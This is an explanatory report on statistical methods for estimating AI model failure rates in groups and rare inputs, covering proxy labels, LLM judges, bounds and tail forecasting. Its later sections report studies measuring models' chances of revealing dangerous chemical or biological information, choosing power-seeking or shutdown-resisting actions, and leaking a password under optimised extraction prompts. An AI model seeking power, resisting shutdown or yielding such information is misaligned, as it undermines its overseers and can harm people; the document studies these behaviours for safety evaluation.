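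The poor result for weights follows from what each method assumes. Inverting the error rates assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to failure within each true group, while weighting assumes that membership is unrelated to failure among items with the same proxy information. When there is a real gap and the proxy is imperfect, these assumptions can't both be true. In the first worked example, the correct weights are 0.457 for items labelled "member" and 0.011 for the rest, and they give a gap of only 8.4 points, smaller than the 11.2 from hard labels. The COMPAS models probably resemble this example, since a defendant's name has little to do with the prediction once race is known.

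### When a language model judges the outcome

Sometimes the group is known, but a language model judges whether each output is a failure. If the judge's error rates are the same in every group, the observed gap is the true gap times (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity here is the share of real failures that the judge flags. But the judge may make more errors on some groups than on others.

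Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that a model's labelling errors reversed a trend in 1.25 million comments on news sites. Human raters had already labelled the comments for toxicity, and Yue compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 5.5. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more. People use these words more often in replies, especially deep in a thread. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the raters' labels, but rose by 0.93 according to Haiku's. In a sample of the comments, replacing "you" with "they" and similar words removed about two-thirds of the difference between the two trends.

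The textbook correction, dividing by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), made the result worse. It reverses the shrinkage caused by evenly spread errors, but it also enlarges any pattern created by uneven errors. It increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

High agreement with human raters doesn't rule out this problem. Yue calculated that a labeller with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 (very high agreement, corrected for chance) could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, even if it flagged the same number of comments as the raters. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, 2025) makes the same point about predicted data in general.

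### Correcting the result with a hand-labelled sample

A more reliable approach is to have people label a random sample of the items and use it to measure the error in the final result. In prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

estimate = average machine label on all items + average of (human label − machine label) on the sample

Suppose a language model marks 12% of all outputs as failures. In a random sample of 200, it marks 13%, while people mark 9% of the same outputs. The corrected estimate is 12 + (9 − 13), or 8%. This estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, though a poor model makes it noisier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that limits the added noise by giving unhelpful predictions less weight.

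The evaluator must know each item's chance of entering the sample, and every item's chance must be above zero, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains for a related method. The machine labeller also must not have been trained on the sample's human labels. Otherwise, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), its errors on the sample will look too small and the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

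Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, extend this approach to cases where the machine predicts group membership instead of the outcome. The evaluator calculates the gap from proxy labels on the items that nobody has labelled by hand, then adds the gap from human labels on the hand-labelled sample minus the gap from proxy labels on the same sample. In the example where the proxy missed the members who failed most, this gives on average 6.1 + (25 − 6.1) = 25, the true gap. The method needs no assumption about the proxy's errors, but its confidence intervals are reliable only for large samples.

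The human labels still determine most of the precision. If people label 1,000 of the 10,000 items in that example, the sample will contain about 50 subgroup members. The standard error of the gap would be about 6.5 points with human labels alone and 5.5 with the proxy added. Labelling about 1,400 items without the proxy would reduce the error by roughly the same amount.

Kluger and colleagues' method also lets the evaluator sample some items more heavily than others. For example, people could label 500 of the items that the proxy classifies as members and 500 of the rest. The first 500 would contain about 229 members, but the second would contain only five or six, all misclassified by the proxy and each standing for about 18 items. Those five or six would account for more than 90% of the remaining variance in the group's estimated failure rate.

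Small random samples can also make confidence intervals unreliable. Yue simulated audits with 250 human labels and found that 95% intervals from a tuned version of prediction-powered inference contained the true value 89% of the time on average, and only 55% in the worst case. Yue's method, Threadsafe, labels more of the comments that strongly affect the result and are hard to predict. Its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

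Yue also tested a simpler remedy, which calibrates the machine's probabilities using a sample of human labels and then averages the calibrated probabilities over all comments. This method's intervals for the trends contained the true value in 21% of audits with 250 labels and 5% with 8,000. Extra labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value because the calibration didn't remove the pattern in the errors.

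In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked whether a language model's probabilities are more useful than its hard labels once people have labelled a sample. If a model gives a sentence a 60% chance of being opinion, a hard label of "opinion" loses that uncertainty. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and then estimated how the categories varied between groups, such as left-wing, right-wing and centrist news outlets.

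For each text, they replaced the machine's prediction g with

g + (human label − g) / π

if a person had labelled the text, and left it as g otherwise. Here π is the text's chance of being in the human sample. If π is 10%, a prediction of 0.6 becomes 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.1, or 4.6, when the human label is 1. The large value compensates for similar texts that nobody labelled.

Probabilities gave smaller errors than hard labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset with the correction, but in only five without it. When Wang and Li used the model's output directly as g, probabilities reduced the error by 3% to 21%. When they first trained a simple model on the human labels to improve the predictions, the reduction was 0.6% to 4%, but the 95% intervals contained the true value about 93% to 95% of the time.

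Correcting the bias also adds noise, which can outweigh the benefit when there are few human labels. On the protest reports, the typical error was 3.5 to 4.1 percentage points with uncorrected probabilities and 4.1 to 4.3 after the more elaborate correction, which used 450 human labels. But an evaluator without the true answers wouldn't know that the uncorrected results were better, and more machine labels wouldn't reduce the bias in those results.

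Wang and Li acknowledge that this kind of correction can't remove errors in the human labels. It also requires some true labels. Where the law or privacy concerns prevent evaluators from collecting any, they may only be able to calculate a range of possible gaps.

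## Bounding the failure rate of groups that cannot be labelled

Even without any true labels, evaluators can calculate how high or low a group's failure rate could be.

### A ceiling from the overall failure rate

A group can't have more failures than the whole test. If F is the overall failure rate and a is the group's prevalence, the group's failure rate f satisfies

f ≤ F / a

Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 items, or 2%, and 50 of the items belong to an unlabelled group. The group's failure rate is at most 20 out of 50, or 40%, and it reaches that ceiling only if all 20 failures fall within the group. The same ceiling applies to every group that makes up at least 5% of the items, including groups that nobody has thought of. For groups that make up 2% or less, the ceiling is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

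The overall failure rate is an estimate. With 20 failures in 1,000 randomly chosen items, a 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.9%, which raises the ceiling from 40% to 58%. Every group's ceiling comes from the same bound on the overall rate, so evaluators don't need to adjust for the number of groups, unlike with the simultaneous confidence bounds described earlier.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to prediction intervals. Its example is a doctor who tells each patient the range by which a drug should lower their blood pressure. The doctor could use ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients to ensure they are right for at least 95% of every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, since 0.5% divided by 10% is 5%. These ranges would usually be too wide to help, but Barber and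 colleagues prove that no method can do much better without making assumptions about the data or restricting which groups count.

Their theorem is about prediction intervals, but lowering the ceiling on failure rates also requires information about the group, such as a proxy or a limit on which attributes can define it. Without that information, a group that makes up 5% of the items could be any 5% of them, and one of those possible groups always contains every failure.

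### Narrowing the range with a proxy

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an evaluator with two separate datasets. One contains the model's results and a proxy for group membership, such as each person's address. The other, such as a census, contains the proxy and the group but not the results. The evaluator can't match individuals between the datasets.

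The evaluator can still divide people into strata, each containing everyone with the same proxy value. Suppose that 30% of a stratum belongs to the group and the model fails on 10% of the stratum. If m is the share of the stratum that both belongs to the group and fails, the other shares follow:

| | Model fails | Model succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | m | 30% − m | 30% |
| Non-members | 10% − m | 60% + m | 70% |
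| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so m must be between 0% and 10%. Dividing m by 30% gives a failure rate for members between 0% and 33%. The data fit every value in this range equally well.

The general rule is known as the Fréchet-Hoeffding inequalities. If q is the share of a stratum that belongs to the group and f is the share on which the model fails, then

max(0, q + f − 1) ≤ m ≤ min(q, f)

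The upper limit holds because the members on whom the model fails can't outnumber either the members or the failures. The lower limit is above zero only when the group's share of the stratum and the model's failure rate there add up to more than 100%. If 95% of a stratum belongs to the group and the model fails on 10%, non-members can account for at most half of the failures, so at least 5% of the stratum must be members on whom the model fails.

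To combine the strata, the evaluator adds up the largest possible number of failing members in each and divides by the total number of members. Adding up the smallest possible numbers gives the lower limit. Here is an invented test with an overall failure rate of 2% and a group that makes up 5% of the items:

| | Items | Members | Failures | Most members who could have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
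| First stratum | 1,000 | 410 | 20 | 20 |
| Second stratum | 9,000 | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Whole test | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 110 |

The ceiling falls from 40% to 22%, or 110 out of 500. The improvement comes from the second stratum, which has 180 failures but only 90 members. If every stratum had more members than failures, the proxy wouldn't lower the ceiling.

The lower limit is still zero. It rises above zero only if, in some stratum, the group's share and the failure rate add up to more than 100%. If the model fails on 2% of a stratum, for example, more than 98% of that stratum would have to belong to the group. When failures are rare, a proxy is therefore much better at ruling out a very high failure rate than at proving that a group has a problem.

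In this example, the gap in failure rate between members and non-members could be anywhere from −2.1 to +21.1 percentage points. The probability weights that Chen and colleagues proposed would give a failure rate of 2% for both groups, because they assume that members and non-members in the same stratum fail equally often. A gap of zero is possible, but nothing in the data favours it over the other possible values.

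A better proxy narrows the range, but more data of the same kind doesn't, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing which people in each stratum failed. The range shrinks to a single value if each stratum contains only members or only non-members, or if the model fails on everyone or no one in it. A proxy that predicts failure can therefore be as useful as one that predicts group membership.

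Extra assumptions can also narrow the range. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which accurate group probabilities, used without a threshold, give the exact gap. It also shows that the data still bound the gap when a key condition fails.

Kallus and colleagues tested their method on 14,903 US mortgage applications for which lenders had recorded race. They hid this information and used the applicant's county, income or both as proxies. The ranges for the racial gaps in approval rates all contained the true gap, but they were wide and included zero. County was more informative than income, and using both was little better than using county alone. For income, they also assumed that people with similar incomes have similar patterns of race and approval. Even when they made this assumption as strict as the data allowed, the size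 of the gap between white and Black applicants remained unclear.

A second test gave more definite results. It used data on 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies greatly between patients. The researchers trained a model to recommend a high or low dose, and measured how often it correctly recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. With genetic variants as the proxy, the whole range of possible differences between Asian patients and everyone else was below zero, so the model was worse at identifying Asian patients who needed a high dose. Adding the patients' other medications as a second proxy showed that the model did better for Black patients than for everyone else. These proxies worked well because they predicted both race and the right dose. Even with both, it remained unclear whether the model did better for white or Black patients.

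### The worst group that chosen attributes can define

The second way to lower the ceiling is to limit which groups count. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) have the evaluator choose a set of attributes, Z, such as age, location and image quality. They then estimate the worst-case subpopulation failure rate, which is the highest average failure rate of any group that these attributes can define and whose prevalence is at least a. The evaluator doesn't need to list the groups or divide age into bands.

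Let μ(Z) be the model's failure rate on items with attributes Z. The worst possible group consists of the items with the highest values of μ(Z), up to a share a of the total. Its average failure rate is

W(a) = min over η of { η + average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) / a }

The minimum occurs when the cutoff η separates the worst share a of the items from the rest, and the formula then gives the average of μ(Z) over those items. Financial analysts use the same formula, called conditional value at risk, to calculate the average loss in the worst cases.

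Suppose the attributes show that 10% of inputs fail at a rate of 11% and the rest at 1%. The overall failure rate is 2%, as before. The worst 5% of inputs all come from the part that fails at 11%, so their failure rate is 11% rather than 40%. The worst 20% of inputs are half from that part and half from the part that fails at 1%, so their failure rate is 6%.

| Smallest group considered | Ceiling from the overall rate | Worst case using Z |
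|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs | 40% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 4% | 3% |

An evaluator who doesn't know what size of group to consider can start by setting the highest acceptable failure rate. Li and colleagues define a certificate, a*, as the smallest value of a for which W(a) is within that limit. If the limit is 6%, the certificate in this example is 20%, so every group definable from Z that makes up at least 20% of inputs has a failure rate of at most 6%. A smaller certificate is better because it covers smaller groups.

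The result covers only groups that Z can define. In the example, speakers of an unrecorded accent could make up 5% of inputs and account for every failure. Their failure rate would then be 40%, but the worst case calculated from Z would still be 11%. The result extends to an unrecorded group if the model fails on its members no more often than on other people with the same Z, but evaluators can't check this without labels.

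The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of attributes. If Z reveals nothing about failures, the worst case is 2% for groups of every size. If Z includes the whole input and the correct answer, as Li and colleagues allow, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, Z can identify each failure and the worst case rises back to the 40% ceiling. A low worst-case rate can mean that the model performs evenly, or only that the evaluator chose uninformative attributes.

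### Estimating the worst case

The evaluator sees whether each item failed, but not the underlying failure rate μ(Z) for items like it. Li and colleagues estimate the worst case in two stages, followed by a correction:

1. **Predict failures.** Divide the evaluation data into several parts, set one aside, and train a model on the others to predict the failure rate from Z.
2. **Average the worst predictions.** Apply this model to the part set aside and average its predictions over the worst share a of the items.
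3. **Correct the average.** Add the average of (actual result − prediction) over the same items, where the actual result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
4. **Repeat.** Set aside each part in turn and average the estimates.

Suppose the part set aside has 5,000 items, so the worst 5% contains 250. The model predicts that 14% of these will fail, but only 28 do. The correction is therefore −2.8 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 11.2%. When the selected items make up exactly the share a, the corrected estimate equals their actual failure rate. Measuring that rate on the part set aside avoids the exaggeration that comes from finding and measuring a bad group on the same data.

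The correction can't fix a poor choice of items. If the first-stage model misses the pattern in the failures, it will select the wrong 250 items, and the estimate will tend to be too low, which makes the evaluated model look safer than it is. The theoretical error limits that Li and colleagues derive therefore depend on how well the first stage predicts failures. An evaluator who relies on the certificate needs evidence that the first-stage model predicts them well.

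Small groups also require more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which uses the same worst-case average to study AI agents, shows that estimating this average can take about 1/a times as many items as estimating the overall average to the same accuracy. For the worst 5%, that is 20 times as many.

### Tests on drug doses, satellite images and hospital patients

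Li and colleagues compared four models that predict warfarin doses, using data on 4,788 patients. They included all the available features in Z, including age, race, genetic markers and other illnesses. Earlier work had found that a simple linear model had the best average accuracy, and in this comparison it also did about as well as the others on the worst groups. But for the worst 5% of patients, the models' squared error was up to six times the average. This is a serious gap, though well below the maximum of 20 times the average that would apply without any attributes.

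The second experiment used four models that sort satellite images of buildings and land into 62 categories. The researchers calculated the worst-case loss on 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier, then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Z included the location, region and cloud cover. Three models had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before training on satellite images. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, was based on CLIP.

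| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case loss, by a larger margin for smaller groups. Choosing by worst-case loss would therefore have picked the model that was most accurate on the later images. When the researchers added the correct category to Z, the worst-case loss rose substantially for every model.

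This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four models and one dataset, and the researchers included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier studies had found that it performed well when the data changed. The experiment shows that the method can detect a known advantage, but not how often it would pick the best model from an unfamiliar set.

In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) use a similar method, AFISP, to look for specific groups. They tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will get worse, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 for the worst 5% of stays. They set a minimum AUC of 0.944, based on the performance of a simpler model, and found that the worst subset fell below it when it made up about 10% of stays or less. This 10% plays the same role as the certificate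 a*.

However, AFISP chooses the patients with the highest expected loss. Because AUC compares pairs of patients instead of averaging over individuals, another group of the same size could have a lower AUC. The 10% figure is therefore a useful warning level, but it doesn't guarantee that all larger groups meet the minimum.

AFISP then uses a rule-learning algorithm to describe the patients in the worst subset. It found 13 groups, some overlapping. The lowest AUC was 0.81, for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine groups required more than one feature to define, so checking each feature separately would have missed them.

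### Why no search is guaranteed to find the worst group

AFISP and the first stage of the worst-case estimate both rely on a learning algorithm to find where failures concentrate. Combining attributes soon produces too many groups to check directly.

Kearns and colleagues show that the main difficulty is computation. The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. But they prove that searching for an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which is hard to solve in general.

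In agnostic learning, an algorithm looks for the most accurate rule in a given family without assuming that any of the rules is perfect. In the weak version, it only has to find a rule that beats guessing, provided that some rule in the family does so by a set margin. An auditor can turn an audit into this kind of problem by training a rule to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes, such as race and age. If the classifier treats a large enough group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps predict the classifier's decisions.

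Suppose a classifier gives a positive result to half of all people, but to 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Everyone else must get a positive result 42.5% of the time. The rule "positive for members, negative for everyone else" correctly predicts 80% of the classifier's decisions for members and 57.5% for the rest. That is 62% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

The argument also works in reverse. If a rule predicts the decisions with 62% accuracy, then either the people it predicts will get a positive decision or those it predicts will get a negative one must get positive decisions at a different rate from the whole population. Kearns and colleagues measure this difference by multiplying the gap in rates by the group's share of the population, which in the example gives 30 points × 20%, or 6 percentage points. Their proof guarantees a difference of at least half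 the rule's advantage over guessing. The advantage here is 12 points, so the guaranteed minimum is also 6 points. The same argument applies to false positives if the auditor includes only people who should get a negative decision.

A fast method that could audit any classifier would therefore also solve weak agnostic learning quickly. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can do this in the worst case, even for simple families of rules such as conjunctions ("female and over 60") and linear thresholds, which add up weighted attributes and check whether the total exceeds a cutoff.

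Kearns and colleagues reply that machine learning works in practice despite worst-case results. Methods such as logistic regression often find accurate rules without a guarantee that they will. The equivalence holds for each dataset, so a method that solves the learning problem on a dataset can also audit it. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search data about communities and crime for groups defined by linear thresholds on 18 attributes, and found violations that checks on single attributes could miss.

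AFISP provides some further evidence that such shortcuts can work. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared it with Slice Finder, which checked all 34,716 groups defined by one or two features and reported 748 with poor performance. These included all 13 of AFISP's groups, and most of the 748 were similar to at least one of the 13. But this comparison was possible only because Slice Finder used at most two features at a time.

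### When the test contains few or no members

All of these methods need the test to contain enough members of the group. A random test of 500 items has an 8% chance (0.995⁵⁰⁰) of containing no members of a group with 0.5% prevalence. On average, it contains two or three. If it contains two and the model succeeds on both, the 95% upper confidence bound on the group's failure rate is still 78%.

For a group with n independently chosen members and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

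1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 30 members and no failures, it gives a bound of 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule's use in medicine to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned that seeing no complications doesn't mean there is no risk.

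The number of items needed rises quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence requires 299 prompts with no harmful responses. For a limit of 0.1%, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives about 2,995. Both figures assume independent items, so 299 slight variations on one prompt would provide much less evidence.

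Kaur also measures how strongly a result without failures favours a safer model over a riskier one. If 30 members of a group are tested, such a result is about five times as likely at a true failure rate of 5% as at 10%, but only about 1.2 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. Testing 30 members therefore provides useful evidence against frequent failures but almost none against rare ones.

Checking several groups widens the bounds. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which tests when a medical model's predictions are safe to act on, reports one subgroup with 42 cases and no errors. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 7%, but after correcting for the number of statements it tests, the paper can rule out only error rates above 21.6%. It doesn't certify a subgroup whose bound is above the acceptable limit, even if the subgroup has no observed errors. The certificate for the whole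 population can still be valid.

The rule of three can also limit the prevalence of a group that doesn't appear in the test at all. If a particular group is missing from 500 random items, its prevalence is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%. For any missing group on a list of M groups, Colombi and colleagues give a bound of about

ln(M / 0.05) / n

If the list has 20 groups, a random sample of 500 items is 95% sure to include at least one item from every group with a prevalence of at least 1.2%. Lowering that threshold to 0.5% would require about 1,200 items.

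Colombi and colleagues show that counting only the missing groups makes the bound too low, because the evaluator would be choosing the number of groups after seeing the data. They offer a tighter bound that uses how often each group appeared. They also prove that if the number of possible groups is unlimited, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone. A bound that also uses the observed counts is still possible, under a mild condition on how common the groups are. Even then, the evaluator must be able to recognise each group when it appears.

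If nobody can recognise a group's members, the evaluator can still combine the rule of three with the ceiling F / a. Suppose a model has no failures on 6,000 random items. Its overall failure rate is probably below 3/6,000, or 0.05%, so a group with a prevalence of 0.5% probably has a failure rate of at most 10%. Testing 30 labelled members and finding no failures would give the same bound, and 6,000 random items contain 30 members on average. Labels add little here because there are no failures to assign to groups. If the model had failed on 2% of the 6,000 items, the ceiling would be 100%, and the evaluator would need labels or a good proxy to find out how many of the group's members were among the 120 failures.

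## Forecasting failures on inputs rarer than the test set contains

The methods in the previous section need a test set that includes members of the group. For a widely used language model, the test set may contain none of the prompts that cause the worst failures. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users may then send it billions a day. If one prompt in a million is of a certain kind, a test of 10,000 prompts probably contains none, while a billion prompts contain about 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict a model's behaviour on these rarer prompts from its behaviour on the test prompts.

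### What a single run of each prompt misses

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

A pass-or-fail test that runs each prompt once reveals little about a prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% will pass 99% of the time, and one with a probability of one in a billion will almost always pass. The test will usually record the same result for both, even though the first prompt is far more likely to fail and similar prompts may fail even more often.

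In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B always chose the most likely next word, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. These higher figures depend on a very accurate judge, because an automatic judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if there were none.

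### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
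4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n should reach, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The paper's own formula has the wrong sign for b.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest elicitation probability is 1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and all ten scores lie on a line. Then a is about −3.32 and b about −11.98, which gives these forecasts:

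| One prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 56% | Forecast |

The pattern is easier to see in −log₁₀ p, which halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, from 4 to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three things. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment prompts, which is about 32% for 100,000 prompts in this example. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of 50%, it is about one in 540,000. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every prompt once.

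In the example, running each of the 1,000 test prompts once would produce no failures about 98% of the time. But extending the line to 100,000 prompts gives an average of nearly six failures and a more than 99% chance of at least one. About four-fifths of those failures would come from prompts with scores that fewer than one in 1,000 prompts reach, so the forecast depends mostly on the part of the line beyond the test data.

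Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives the reason for expecting a line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is roughly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue for this type partly by analogy with how a language model's error falls as its training grows, so whether the line fits has to be tested mainly by experiment.

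### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments covered 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. For each topic, a model trained to comply with any request wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test set. For the worst-query risk, they used another 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment.

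A second set of experiments examined undesirable actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, instructions that set up a model for a particular job. Here the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the undesirable action.

The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

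| Behaviour | Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Undesirable actions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Undesirable actions | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better on every measure, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. For dangerous information, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

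Most of the results for dangerous information concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence or a keyword within it. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method forecast the increase past 50% in 75% of cases.

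The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would mean extending the line to a deployment a million times as large as the test, and nobody has checked a forecast at that ratio.

### When users send different prompts

The forecast assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts people will send. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both sets from the same pool. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

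Even small changes in wording can affect how likely a model is to answer a request harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one hostile request, the estimated chance that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would answer harmfully was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewrite.

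Evidence from real use is more reassuring, but it concerns more common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next answer, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, using the earlier model's conversations would alone have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest error overall was a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real system accurately.

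A model's behavior on the rarest prompts could change completely without much effect on these average rates. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%.

### When the tail doesn't follow the line

The method also assumes that scores beyond the test continue along the same line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that extreme value theory doesn't guarantee this at the test sizes evaluators use. For example, the highest values from a bell curve eventually follow a Gumbel distribution, but the bell curve's log S keeps bending downwards, so a straight line forecasts scores that are too high.

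They also show that the forecast tends to be too high even when the line is correct. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the fitted line too flat, so it reaches high scores too soon. By their figures, the average forecast score for one prompt in 100,000 in the worked example would be about 0.63 too high, which would turn a true probability of 32% into a forecast of 54%. The error grows as the forecast extrapolates further, as Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments, though for safety an overestimate is better than an underestimate.

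A separate group of dangerous prompts can cause the opposite error. Suppose that one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a group with an elicitation probability of 90%, perhaps because it uses an unusual language or format. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The group would then have no effect on the ten highest scores, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 32%. But the deployment would include about five of these prompts, and the model would probably fail on four or five of them. The forecast is too low because it extends a smooth line from test scores that don't include the group, and the group's scores are well above that line.

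Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation with a small language model told to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and a few contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. In one illustration, the line forecast a highest leak probability of about 35%, but the true figure was about 93%.

The researchers then trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. The simplest version of this training often made models more predictable by making them fail more. After the researchers blocked changes that increased risk, the squared forecast error for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60, and leaks became much rarer. On a larger model, the error fell by a factor of only 1.4. The training used examples of the rare prompts, so it doesn't help with a group nobody knows about.

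The shape of the tail also depends on what the score measures. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real chatbot conversations, using measures such as answer length and toxicity. The forecasts were too low for one measure and much too high for others, in some cases probably because the measure had a maximum that the line did not account for. A good fit for one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for another.

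### Measuring very small elicitation probabilities

Even without extrapolation, measuring the scores requires many sampled answers. In the worked example, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.01%, so seeing ten failures would take about 100,000 answers to that prompt alone.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

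estimated probability = (1/k) Σᵢ hᵢ · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give that answer. Suppose 20 of 100 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then (20 × 1/1,000)/100, or 0.02%. At that rate, finding one failure by sampling the original model would take 5,000 answers on average. In the paper's tests, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

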